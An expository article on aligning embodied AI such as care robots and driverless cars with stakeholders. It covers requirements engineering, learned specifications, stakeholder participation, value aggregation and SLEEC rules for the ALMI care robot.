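# Aligning robots and other embodied AI with their surroundings and with the people they affect

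## What it means for a machine that acts physically to meet a requirement

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a body. Examples include driverless cars and robots that deliver packages, patrol public spaces or help care for older people. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place it in the overlap between classical robots, such as factory arms, which have a body but little autonomy, and agentic software, which works towards goals with some autonomy but has no body. They admit that the label is partly marketing, since it sets recent products apart from decades of robotics. Researchers studied robot safety long before anyone used the term.

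Aligning such a machine means getting it to behave as its stakeholders need. A stakeholder is anyone who uses, runs or regulates the machine, or is affected by it. For an assistive robot in the home of a woman with mild impairments, the stakeholders include the woman, the daughter who set it up, the visiting nurse, and a plumber who comes across it in the hallway. They need things like safety, privacy and help in an emergency. Someone has to work out how the robot can meet those needs with its camera, microphone, motors and phone connection.

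Software without a body can also do serious damage, and Perlo and colleagues treat many of the risks of embodied AI as extensions of general AI risks. But a body changes the consequences of a mistake, because nobody can undo a broken hip the way a user can delete a bad paragraph. Perlo and colleagues' hypothetical examples include a humanoid robot that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table and a peacekeeping robot that injures an innocent passer-by.

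Bystanders have not consented to the robots around them. A pedestrian can't opt out of the cars on the street the way someone who dislikes a chatbot can avoid using it. Driverless cars in the United States passed stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026, and the children who ride school buses had never agreed to share the road with them. Robots that only observe people also do so without their consent. They carry sensors into places that fixed cameras don't reach, and Perlo and colleagues warn that the robots' recordings may be used to train later models without the informed consent of the people observed.

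Stopping a machine that acts physically is itself an action, and whether it is safe depends on the surroundings. In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, Rueß (2022) recalls Tay, a chatbot that turned nasty on a social network and whose operators solved the problem by taking it offline. He also describes a robotic copilot that has to take over when there is smoke in the cockpit and an orderly handover to the human pilot is impossible. The copilot is hypothetical, but everyday machines can also be dangerous to stop. A car that halts in a fast lane creates a new hazard, as does a care robot that goes limp while someone is leaning on it. According to Rueß, current safety engineering usually relies on a human operator as the last fallback, which is little use if the operator is asleep, far away or incapacitated.

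### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for, has a compact way of stating this dependence on the surroundings. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). Zave writes of that paper that the environment is "the only thing" that matters when it comes to requirements. She and Jackson distinguish three kinds of statement.

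- A requirement, R, is a condition that should hold in the world once the system is in use.
- A specification, S, describes what the machine itself must do, in terms of what it can sense and control.
- A domain assumption is a statement about the surroundings that must be true if meeting the specification is to meet the requirement. K stands for all of these together.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) distinguishes the statements by grammatical mood. The requirement R and the specification S express wishes, whereas the domain knowledge K claims to state facts. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* glossary, which draws on the "Four dark corners" paper, describes factual statements as true "without or in spite of the machine". The builder can make S true by building well, but cannot make K true.

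The condition that ties the three together, in the notation of *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), is

K, S ⊢ R

The comma means "together with" and ⊢ means "entails", so the formula means that if the surroundings are as K describes them and the machine behaves as S prescribes, R will hold. (Some authors write D, E or ASM instead of K.) Jackson requires that R be deducible from K and S with no further knowledge of the environment. If the deduction relies on the unstated fact that the daughter keeps her phone by the bed, that fact belongs in K, even if everyone involved already knows it. K and S must also be consistent with each other, because contradictory premises entail anything and would make the test worthless. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) includes this condition in its statement of the problem.

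S cannot simply tell the machine to bring about R, the outcome people want, because the machine interacts with the world at only a few points, which Jackson calls shared phenomena. His example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the floor, but the controller has no direct access to the car's position. It can switch a motor, and it can read a sensor that comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off, so the controller cuts the motor when the sensor comes on, and the car stops a quarter of an inch short of the floor, which is good enough. If wear in the machinery stretches those 8 inches to 12, the controller does exactly what it did before, but the car stops almost four inches too high.

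Some requirements have no specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment can't detect which passenger pressed which button, so no program could do this, and the customer would have to change either the equipment or the requirement.

### A robot that calls for help

The textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements* works through a smartwatch that detects falls. A version for the home robot goes like this:

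- **R:** A person who falls at home gets help.
- **S:** Whenever the fall detector fires, the robot calls the emergency contact within 30 seconds.
- **K1:** Falls happen only where the detector can see the floor.
- **K2:** A fall in view makes the detector fire.
- **K3:** Someone answers the call.
- **K4:** Whoever answers comes, or sends somebody.

S has the form that Jackson requires of a specification: whenever some condition is true, the machine must cause some event within a set time. The machine must be able to evaluate the condition from what has crossed its interface, and to control the event. If the woman falls, the detector fires (K1 and K2), the robot calls (S), someone picks up (K3), and help arrives (K4). This establishes R, using S and all four K statements.

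Suppose she falls between the bed and the wall, out of the camera's view. The detector doesn't fire, so the robot doesn't call. This doesn't violate S, because S only covers what happens when the detector fires, and an engineer reading the log would find nothing wrong. Or suppose the camera does catch the fall and the robot calls after twelve seconds, but the phone is on silent. The woman is still on the floor, even though the robot has again done everything S requires.

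One response is to write a better S. The robot could try a second contact, or go and look when it hasn't seen her for an hour. This would help because meeting R would depend more on S and less on K. But the new S needs its own assumptions (the second contact is awake, the bedroom door is open), and K can never be eliminated, because S can refer only to the sensors and motors. Another response is to change the home instead of the software, by moving the bed or paying for a call centre with staff on duty all night. *Gathering Requirements* quotes Jackson on this point, who thought many development problems require engineering of the world as well as engineering in it. A third response is to accept a weaker R, such as "if she falls in the living room, the robot places a call", which is more honest but much less useful to her.

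The two bad nights show why it helps to have separate words for two kinds of success. *Compliance* means that the system does what its specification says. *Validity* means that the specification still secures what stakeholders need in the current surroundings. On both nights, the robot complied with an invalid specification.

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, makes a closely related distinction between verification and validation. Verification checks whether the program satisfies S, and whether S satisfies the stated R given the stated K. Validation checks whether the stated R and K are the right ones. Compliance covers only the first part of verification, and validity covers the rest. He regards verification as objective in principle, at least where the statements are precise enough, and validation as unavoidably subjective, since two people can disagree about what is true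 of the world or what the real requirements are. His example is a password system that works in an office but fails in a care home, where the residents share their passwords because they can't remember them. An auditor who checked only compliance would pass the same software in both buildings.

Strictly speaking, the entailment itself doesn't decay. If R follows from K and S today, it follows for ever, in the way that a theorem does. What decays is the truth of K, and sometimes R as a statement of what people need. (Logicians distinguish a valid argument from a sound one, which also has true premises. Validity in the engineer's sense is nearer to the logician's soundness.)

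People have died partly because software complied with a specification that was not valid. *Gathering Requirements* describes Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Engaging reverse thrust in the air is extremely dangerous, so the aircraft's software was required to prevent it. The software could not directly sense whether the aircraft was in the air, so its specification was to block reverse thrust unless each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The runway was wet and the wind strong. The wheels aquaplaned and one landing gear carried too little weight, so neither condition held for several seconds after touchdown, and the software blocked reverse thrust as specified. Easterbrook counts this as a major factor among several in the accident, and puts the death toll at two. Adding a component that blocks dangerous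 actions may therefore not make a machine safe, because blocking seems cautious but also relies on assumptions about the world.

Even the plain words in R need precise definitions before the scheme can be used. Someone has to decide, for example, whether sliding slowly off the sofa counts as a fall, or whether a voice on the phone counts as help. Jackson wants each basic term to come with a rule for recognising the thing it names, and he thinks a lapse of this sort contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A control-panel light was supposed to show whether a valve was shut, but it showed whether current was reaching the electromagnet that moved the valve, and the valve was open. Jackson holds that no recognition rule is perfect, but that each must be good enough for the world as it will be while the system is in service.

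In this scheme, R also either follows or doesn't. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* objects that this leaves no place for preferences and trade-offs. The fall detector involves such a trade-off, because a more sensitive detector catches more falls but also makes more needless calls. *Gathering Requirements* points out that people who get too many false alarms may stop wearing the watch, and then the assumption that they wear it is false. Jackson recognized the general problem that K has to describe the surroundings as they will be with the machine running in them, and he singles out human habits as notoriously hard to predict. The model still seems worth keeping, but R for a real robot will often be a rate or a balance that somebody chose, and that choice needs defending separately from the proof.

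### When part of the specification comes from data

So far S has been a sentence that somebody wrote, but in a machine that learns, much of S is not written by anyone. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, study a minimal automatic braking system with two components. One is a controller with fixed logic, which brakes when the other, a trained model, reports a pedestrian within a set distance. Engineers trained the model on examples instead of writing down what should count as a pedestrian. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes such a model as "a learned specification derived from data". Leaving the rule unwritten makes sense because, as *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) explains, when the input is as large as a camera image, it is hard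 to state either the function or the conditions under which it should work.

The unwritten part of S can include behavior that no engineer asked for, such as braking less reliably for children. Bennaceur and colleagues ran their system in a driving simulator and varied the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly in some cases with children who appeared small, some with pedestrians crossing from left to right, and some with bad weather. The system was simple and the tests were simulated, and the researchers don't claim that their search finds every failure, but the results show that reading the written S would not have revealed the problem.

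Whether the car was non-compliant or its specification was invalid depends on what one takes S to be. If S is "detect pedestrians", the model violated it. But *Gathering Requirements* gives a more literal specification for a learned fall detector, which is to report a fall when the sensor readings resemble those in the training data. A detector can meet that specification and still miss a real fall, because the assumption that real falls look like the recorded ones is wrong. In the chapter's hypothetical example, a developer collects all the training falls in one network of senior homes and then sells the device to people who live elsewhere. Some of them have plush carpet, where the same fall produces a different pattern of acceleration. By choosing those homes, the developer set part of S (what the detector responds to) and part of K (that falls elsewhere look alike), probably without documenting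 either. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* also criticizes leaving assumptions implicit in the selection of a training set.

Another problem is that S can now change without anyone editing it, because every retraining replaces the learned part. In one of the textbook's examples, a user falls, feels embarrassed and tells the device that nothing happened. The system records a false alarm, the mislabelled record goes into the next round of training, and the next version learns from it that a real fall was a false alarm.

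A partial fix is to hold the learned component to a written target on a described set of scenes. As an illustration, it might have to fire in at least 99 of every 100 recorded falls across specified rooms and a specified range of light. Testers can then check whether it complies. K also now states the assumption that the scenes in this particular home are like those in the set. Stating the assumption doesn't make it true, but it gives someone a reason to check details of the home such as the carpet.

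### Three layers of context

The discussion so far has also treated R as uncontroversial. Everybody might agree that "a person who falls at home gets help" and still disagree about who decides what counts as help. In *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) argue that governing AI systems means dealing with several layers at once, and they name three.

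The outermost layer is the *sociotechnical context*, which determines which requirements apply and how each stakeholder interprets them. For the home robot, this includes privacy law, the household's customs, and the fact that the daughter may want a call after every stumble while her mother finds an unwanted ambulance humiliating. The next layer is the *context of use*, which determines which requirements the robot must follow in a particular situation, and why, given how critical the situation is and who is involved. A fall at three in the morning with nobody else at home is a different context from a fall with the nurse in the room. The innermost layer is the *system* itself, whose workings someone sometimes has to examine and test directly, for example to check whether the call goes out within 30 seconds.

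These layers roughly match R, K and S, but they aren't fully separate. Bakirtzis and colleagues stress that problems in one layer spread to the others. A limit in the algorithm restricts how the system can be used, and that restriction may then conflict with what regulators or the public expect. If the fall detector doesn't work in the dark, the robot can't cover the night, which may be what the family bought it for. Their framework is a proposal, illustrated with an imagined delivery robot in a city, and it provides no evidence yet that working through the layers produces safer machines. It does show how much a test of the system layer alone leaves out. For example, timing the call in a laboratory doesn't establish whether the mother wanted one.

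The first problem is how to turn R into S. R comes from people who disagree and who use words like "help" and "privacy", while S has to refer to sensor readings and motor commands. Part of the solution is to write social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms as SLEEC rules, which pair a trigger with a response. The second problem is how to keep R true of the actual home or street once K and S entail it, since the software, the surroundings and the norms can all change after the machine goes into service. Bakirtzis and colleagues propose dynamic certification, in which overseers approve a system for narrow uses and then widen, narrow or withdraw the approval as evidence from use comes in.

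## Whose needs count, and how they are found out

Somebody has to find out what belongs in R, the outcome people want from the machine. Requirements engineers call this work elicitation. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) points to an older design approach that supports both direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. For robots, it helps to divide people into finer groups, because people in different positions know different things.

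The user of the home robot knows where she tends to lose her balance and which kinds of help she finds humiliating. Her daughter, as a carer, knows the household's routine and can tell a bad day from an emergency. An operator runs the machine daily, perhaps from a remote support desk, and sees what goes wrong across hundreds of homes, including the calls that nobody answers. A regulator knows the law and sees accident reports from competing companies. A bystander knows what the machine is like for someone who doesn't benefit from it and has had no instructions. The plumber in the hallway, for example, can tell the developer whether he realised the robot was filming him.

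One person can have several of these roles. The daughter is a carer on most days, a user when she changes the settings, and a bystander when the robot records her private conversation with the nurse. Someone who interviews her only as a carer will probably hear about her mother's safety but not her own privacy.

Few of these people know what the equipment can do. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues observe in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) that people without technical training often propose infeasible requirements, while engineers overlook the subtleties of what people ask for. The paper attributes this to the lack of a common language.

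### Ways of finding out

An easy first step is to read the many AI principles that governments and international bodies have published. A panel of experts can then work out what those principles imply for a particular machine. Calinescu and colleagues describe this process for ALMI, a prototype care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. ALMI combines a TIAGo robot (a mobile base with an arm) with software for speech, perception and planning. The relevant documents include UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the European Union's AI Act and data protection law.

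The developers first list what the robot can sense and do, then check which principles those capabilities make relevant and which further capabilities the principles require. A camera that can spot a fall also films visitors, so privacy becomes relevant. A robot that can recognise that someone is unwell comes under a duty of care, so it also needs a way to call for help. The panel then looks for a proxy for each principle, something checkable that stands in for it, and writes rules that use the proxies. If the panel can't find a stable set of rules and capabilities, Calinescu and colleagues think the developers should stop the project, and they consider stopping a good outcome.

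This method can uncover needs that nobody has voiced. Working from principles such as autonomy, researchers revised ALMI's design so that it checks whether the user is busy when a meal reminder is due, and whether she agrees to a call for help after a fall.

But published principles don't settle whose privacy matters most when the nurse is in the room, so a lot depends on who sits on the panel. Calinescu and colleagues recommend including users alongside ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers and regulators. The University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* entry in a repository of such rules lists four authors, none of them described as a user or a carer. Their fields are computer science, engineering, social and moral psychology, and moral psychology with law.

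A much larger panel can have the same gap. In *Digital humanism in requirements engineering for healthcare solutions in the age of AI*, Ouhbi, Levy and colleagues (2026) conclude that democratic participation "remains underexplored" in two frameworks for human-centred AI. One of them, FUTURE-AI, was developed by 117 experts from 50 countries.

Potential users and their carers did help to shape ALMI at another point, when the project worked with them at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona, a major Spanish care provider, to define its two use cases. In one, the robot fetches the ingredients for a simple pasta dish and reminds the user of the cooking steps. In the other, it calls for emergency support if it finds someone on the floor or if there is a fire. The University of York's *Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction (ALMI)* page likewise describes the demonstrator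 as "co-defined" with a dementia-care provider.

People in Barcelona helped choose what the robot was for, and experts seem to have written most of the limits on how it behaves. This division makes some sense, since a person can say whether she would like help with the pasta without knowing any law. It works less well for deciding whether the robot should call an ambulance after she has said no. A likely user is at least as well placed to answer that as a psychologist, but Calinescu and colleagues trace the check for assent to published frameworks, not to the people in Barcelona.

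Surveys reach more people for less money. *Assessing the Acceptability of a Humanoid Robot for Alzheimer's Disease* (2021) reports an online survey of people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, caregivers and the general public. All three groups were positive overall about using a robot in dementia care, and the researchers also collected needs and concerns. A favourable attitude is not enough to establish a requirement, because someone can welcome a robot and still object strongly to having it in the bathroom.

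Nobody has a list of the people affected by robots on the street. *Responsible Service Robots* (van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robots and the City", a four-month project in Brussels that held three workshops with 40 participants in October 2024. Participants started with the city's problems, in areas such as mobility and well-being, before turning to robots. They rated existing service robots on whether the problem each robot addressed mattered and whether the robot solved it. Finally, they built cardboard prototypes, including a help-desk assistant that would translate for people at municipal offices.

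When the organisers demonstrated robots, participants found quick movements unpredictable, which made them trust the robots less. They questioned designs that copy humans or animals for no practical reason, though they found a humanlike robot easier to relate to. They brought up crowds and vandalism several times. According to van der Schoor and colleagues, the international safety standard for personal care robots covers snow, slopes and steps, but not crowd density, unspoken social norms or misbehaviour. A developer who relied on the standard could therefore have assumed, without writing it down, that the pavement would be passable and that nobody would kick the robot.

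The workshops are weaker evidence of what the public wants. Half the participants were civil servants, 35 per cent came from industry and 15 per cent from universities, so nobody took part simply as a resident. The participants also grew keener on robotic solutions as the workshops went on. Van der Schoor and colleagues welcome this because familiarity builds acceptance, but it makes the workshops a poor measure of whether people wanted robots in the first place.

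Language models can be used more narrowly to bring out what people leave unsaid. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two rules for a low battery, one requiring the robot to mute its notifications and the other requiring it to warn the user. Most people would see the conflict, but earlier checking software missed it because it treated "mute" and "warn" as unrelated labels. In the paper's method, a language model proposes relations between the robot's capabilities, for example that two events can't happen together or that one must come before another. A logical filter removes contradictions among the proposals, and stakeholders then reject any proposals that are wrong for their setting.

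The stakeholders' check matters because the model's common sense is generic. For example, muting the robot doesn't conflict with warning the user if she is deaf and the robot warns her with a flashing light. Feng and colleagues evaluated the method with five non-technical stakeholders on several case studies and report that it was effective. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) also uses a model, in this case to help lawyers and ethicists understand the output of a formal checker. In both cases people still supply the needs, rather than a model simulating how stakeholders would react.

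Automation looks riskier when it replaces conversation with the people affected. Damian, Ghimire and colleagues (2025) warn in *REConnect* that tools that extract requirements from app reviews and other feedback systematically under-represent people who say little, and can't detect the mistrust or informal influence that a community's adoption of a system may depend on. Their evidence comes from 26 community software projects in Nepal and Canada, not from robots. But the problem seems likely to be worse for a pavement robot, since the people it passes don't write reviews of it.

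### From what people do to what a group wants

All of these methods produce data such as remarks, ratings and observed behaviour. Turning this data into requirements takes what researchers call value inference. Tzeng and Dignum, following Liscio and colleagues, divide it into three steps: identifying which values are at stake, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining the rankings into one for the group.

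People's values are hard to identify because different values can produce the same behaviour. If the woman tells the robot to shut the bedroom door, she may want privacy or she may be cold. The same value can also support opposite conclusions. Tzeng and Dignum imagine two people who both care about the good of the community, one defending a factory because it brings jobs and the other opposing it because it pollutes.

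People's values are also hard to estimate from their behavior because people compromise. An employee who values honesty may keep something from a client during a negotiation because her manager told her to. An observer who saw only that negotiation would rank honesty too low among her values. Similarly, a robot that watched the woman accept help from a nurse she dislikes might underestimate how much she values her independence.

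Combining people's preferences can fail even when each person's ranking is exactly right. Suppose three people who share a house must decide whom the robot should call first when it finds one of them on the floor. Maria cares most about privacy. Tom wants skilled help and doesn't want to frighten his son. Ines wants the fastest treatment, and she doesn't get on with the nurse.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
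|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Family | Night nurse | Ambulance |
| Tom | Night nurse | Ambulance | Family |
| Ines | Ambulance | Family | Night nurse |

Maria and Ines prefer the family to the nurse, Maria and Tom prefer the nurse to an ambulance, and Tom and Ines prefer an ambulance to the family. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each resident's own ranking is consistent. Whichever option the robot follows, two of the three residents would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

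The order of voting then decides the result. If the residents first choose between family and nurse, the family wins and then loses to the ambulance. If they start with nurse against ambulance, the nurse wins and then loses to the family. The option held back until the end always wins, so an engineer who writes the questionnaire could pick the outcome without noticing. Awarding two points for a first place and one for a second doesn't help either, because all three options score three.

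Cycles needn't be common. Three people can rank three options in 216 combinations, and 12 of those produce a cycle. That is one in 18 if every combination is equally likely, but real preferences aren't random, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the general difficulty. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of turning every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of mild conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. Tzeng and Dignum therefore treat aggregation as a normative problem as well as a technical one. Aggregation is also a recurring concern in the 172 papers reviewed in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025).

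In the shared house, the robot can simply follow the ranking of whoever has fallen, because a fall mainly concerns that person. A delivery robot can't set its speed this way, because it can't go fast for one pedestrian and slowly for another beside him. Somebody has to choose a single speed and decide whether the people most at risk should count for more.

### Should the people at risk have a say?

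The case for letting people who are exposed to a robot's risks help to set its requirements goes roughly like this:

1. A robot puts people near it at risk, including some who didn't choose to be near it.
2. The robot's requirements partly determine how much risk each person bears and who gets the benefits.
3. People should have a say in decisions that put them at risk, especially when the benefits go mostly to others.
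4. So the people a robot puts at risk should have a say in its requirements.

The first two premises are fairly safe. A faster delivery robot serves its customers better but hits pedestrians harder in a collision, and somebody chose its top speed. The third premise is contentious. Drivers don't consult pedestrians before setting out, and few people think they should. A defender can reply that pedestrians did have a say, through the legislators who set the speed limit. That seems right, but it means that "a say" can be quite indirect. It also can't mean a veto, because then a single pedestrian could stop everyone from driving.

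A separate argument, which doesn't need the third premise, is that people near a robot know facts about the surroundings that the developer doesn't, such as which stretch of pavement floods. A specification built on false assumptions will fail them. This is a good reason to ask people, but only until further interviews stop turning up anything new. The moral argument would still hold if the developer already knew all the answers. Most of the studies above bear on the argument from knowledge, since they show people supplying information that the developers lacked, but no study of that kind could establish the third premise.

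Both arguments are hard to apply to passers-by, because nobody knows in advance who will walk past a robot. European data protection law offers one substitute for asking them. A company that films a street without consent, on the ground of its "legitimate interests", must weigh those interests against the rights of the people it films, and part of the test is whether they would reasonably expect to be filmed. Van der Schoor and colleagues think a robot that uses cameras to empty rubbish bins would probably pass.

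But the company has to make this case, so the passer-by gets a guess about her expectations and no say. A better substitute is a representative who answers to people like her, such as a city council, one of the citizen juries that van der Schoor and colleagues recommend, or a body with a duty towards a particular group. The Austin school district, for example, made a request to a driverless-car company on behalf of its pupils. The passer-by therefore still has a claim to be represented. She should arguably also be exposed to less risk than a customer, who could have refused the robot.

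A person with dementia poses a different problem, because everyone knows who she is and somebody is usually ready to speak for her. Her daughter may know her history better than anyone, but the daughter also has interests of her own, including a night's sleep and freedom from worry. A robot that reports every stumble serves those interests whether or not the mother wants the reports. When the daughter says "Mum would want the call", she could mean what her mother wants now, what her mother would have wanted ten years ago, or what would be good for her mother, and these can differ.

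The 2021 survey included people with cognitive impairment or dementia as well as caregivers, so at least some people with these conditions can answer for themselves. All the groups felt positive about robots, but a carer may still give different answers from the person she looks after. It seems best to ask both, to record which answers came from the carer, and to leave some decisions until they arise. For example, a woman who can't discuss a policy on emergency calls may still be able to say "no, leave it" when the robot asks whether to make one.

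### Objections to participation

Participants are rarely typical of the people affected. The Brussels workshops had this problem, and Damian and colleagues cite research which found that participatory design, as usually practised, is a privileged activity that neglects the difficulties of marginalised communities. How much this matters depends on what the panel is for. Coverage matters more than proportions when a panel is meant to discover needs, and a single wheelchair user is enough to reveal that parked robots block the kerb ramp. But an unrepresentative panel has no standing to settle a trade-off between groups, and adding one wheelchair user to forty officials doesn't make it representative.

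People also give their opinions before they have lived with the robot. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes tests of the TIAGo robot in a home-like setting, where it could ask a person in its way to move to the left. The tests concerned safe routes and completed tasks, and the robot did well on both. People in a workshop might find the request polite, but they might feel differently after hearing it for a month in their own kitchens. Damian and colleagues suggest that values may become easier to understand only once software is in use.

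One response is to treat early answers as provisional and ask again later. This is reasonable for annoyances, but it exposes people to the robot first, so the early rounds should concentrate on harms that nobody can undo. Later answers are biased too, because someone who has stopped complaining may have given up rather than come to like the robot.

Finally, participation is slow and expensive. The projects that Damian and colleagues studied involved stakeholders for between four months and three years, which few robot companies would accept for each new town. They cite earlier research in which active user participation supported adoption, usability and project success, but their own 26 projects can't show that participation was worth the time, because there was no comparison group without it. Skipping participation has drawbacks too. Van der Schoor and colleagues cite a protest against robotaxis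 in San Francisco as part of a wider pattern of cities struggling with technology that arrived without proper public discussion or consent. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shared repositories of requirements for each class of application, which would let a second care-robot company start from what the first one learned. That would save the most work on needs that hardly vary between homes, and very little on individual wishes, such as whether a particular woman wants an ambulance.

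## Turning a value into a rule a robot can check

Suppose the woman, her daughter and the nurse all agree in the interviews that the home robot should respect the woman's privacy. The robot has no sensor for privacy, so somebody has to translate the value into conditions on cameras, files and motors. People who agree on the value often disagree about these conditions.

### The values hierarchy

*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes a tool for making this replacement step by step, called a *values hierarchy*. The top level contains values, the most general descriptions of what is good or desirable. The middle level contains norms, which say what respecting a value means in a particular context. The bottom level contains design requirements, which are specific enough to build and test. A norm is close to R, the condition people want to hold in the world, and a design requirement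 is close to S, the machine's specification.

The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes a lecture in which van de Poel applied the hierarchy to housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space. The design requirement is at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, with 40 centimetres of height over at least 65 per cent of the area. That floor area is about three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, so a farmer could meet the requirement and many people would still doubt that the hens were well off.

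Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) stress in *Designing for Human Rights in AI* that the steps down the hierarchy are not deductive. Nobody can derive 450 from "enough", or "enough living space" from "welfare". In the other direction, an engineer can prove that S secures R if the assumptions about the surroundings are true, but not that securing R is enough to fulfil the value.

Even before the first step down, someone has to decide what the value means. Van de Poel calls this conceptualisation, and he finds at least three conceptions of privacy in the moral and legal literature. He applies them to a health app, but they would also produce three different home robots:

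- If privacy is secrecy, the robot should collect as little as possible, perhaps by analysing images on board and deleting them.
- If privacy is control, the robot can share a great deal, but the woman must be able to decide who sees what, and to change her mind.
- If privacy means that information stays within the setting where people find sharing it appropriate, the nurse might get the record of falls but not a recording of the family's dinner.

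An engineer who picks one of these because it suits the existing database has made a moral choice, probably without noticing.

People can also read the hierarchy upwards, by asking what each requirement is for. Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four possible answers. The lower item may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that enables it without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle. For example, a light that shows when the robot's camera is on enables a visitor to object, though it doesn't hide anything itself. If nobody can say what a requirement is for, it may be left over from an earlier product.

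Van de Poel suggested in the lecture that stakeholders could each draw up a hierarchy to find out exactly where they disagree. The mother and daughter might share the value of safety and the norm that help should come after a fall, and disagree only about whether a stumble counts as a fall. That is much easier to discuss than whether the daughter respects her mother.

An audience member asked whether a designer who cares about hens should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel acknowledged that the question matters morally but said his approach doesn't cover it.

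### From a principle to a proxy

The process that Calinescu and colleagues propose for SLEEC rules does leave room for that question, since it can end with the developers abandoning the robot. Its method for writing rules comes from earlier work on a robot that helps people get dressed. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) move from principles to rules for a particular task, but they also expect the task to change how people understand the principles. They write that applying a principle "always involves judgement".

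Calinescu and colleagues sort the robot's capabilities into *events*, which happen at an instant, and *measures*, which the robot can look up at any time. For the care robot ALMI, the events include the start of a mealtime, the detection of a person on the floor and a call to emergency support. The measures include whether the user is occupied and whether she agrees to a call.

Finding a *proxy* for a principle is hard partly because one word can cover many different actions. For dignity in adult care, Townsend and colleagues suggest actions such as using a person's preferred title, letting her make her own tea if she has said she wants to, leaving doors open so that she can move about, and helping her put on religious vestments. A robot can check for each of these much more easily than for dignity itself.

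ALMI uses assent as its proxy for autonomy, and the developers connect assent to a measure called humanAssents, which relies on voice recognition. Each step leaves out part of the original value. Autonomy covers a person's control over her own life, including her ability to plan it, while assent covers one decision at one moment. The measure covers only whether the software classified a sound as a yes, so a hesitant answer like "I suppose so, if you must" has to be recorded as either true or false.

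Somebody must also decide how long consent lasts. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewing only over days or weeks, whereas a robot processes sensor readings in fractions of a second. Asking every time would be maddening, but consent given last month may no longer reflect what the person wants.

The stakeholders then write rules by asking what each capability is for, given the proxies. They often have to return to the list of capabilities as they do this. For example, checking whether the woman is busy respects her autonomy, but ALMI must observe her more closely to do it. That raises privacy concerns again, and the stakeholders may want another rule about what the robot does with those observations.

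If this back-and-forth never settles, Calinescu and colleagues accept several grounds for cancelling the project: the stakeholders can't agree, the extra capabilities are too expensive or don't exist, or the robot is no longer useful once the developers have removed its objectionable capabilities. They seem right to welcome cancellation in such cases. But their running example, ALMI, does end with a set of rules, so it doesn't show whether a company that had already paid for the robot would stop.

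The developers also choose which behaviour to put in the rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies Townsend and colleagues' method to a humanoid robot for diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre and arrives at nine rules. It leaves severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary mission software, whereas ALMI's developers made the response to a fall one of their SLEEC rules.

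### The grammar of a rule

A rule needs a form that a lawyer can read and a computer can check. Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, present a small language for this, which they designed with help from ethicists, lawyers and people in health and social care. A rule in this language can have five parts:

- **Trigger:** the event that brings the rule into play.
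- **Guard:** an optional condition on the measures, which must also be true.
- **Response:** what the robot must do, or must not do.
- **Time limit:** an optional period for the response.
- **Defeater:** an optional "unless" clause that cancels the response or puts another in its place.

The language also has an "otherwise" clause for when the robot misses a deadline. One rule for the dressing robot requires it to check the user's health within 30 seconds, or otherwise call for support. Eight people, including lawyers, philosophers and roboticists, tried the language on their own projects and found it intuitive, though the trial was preliminary and the language's developers ran it.

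Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for ALMI. As first written, they come to this:

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Time limit | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mealtime arrives | Inform the user | 10 minutes | If she is occupied, remind her later |
| R2 | Smoke alarm goes off | Call emergency support | 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | Robot detects a person on the floor | Call emergency support | 4 minutes | If the person doesn't assent, don't call for 4 minutes |

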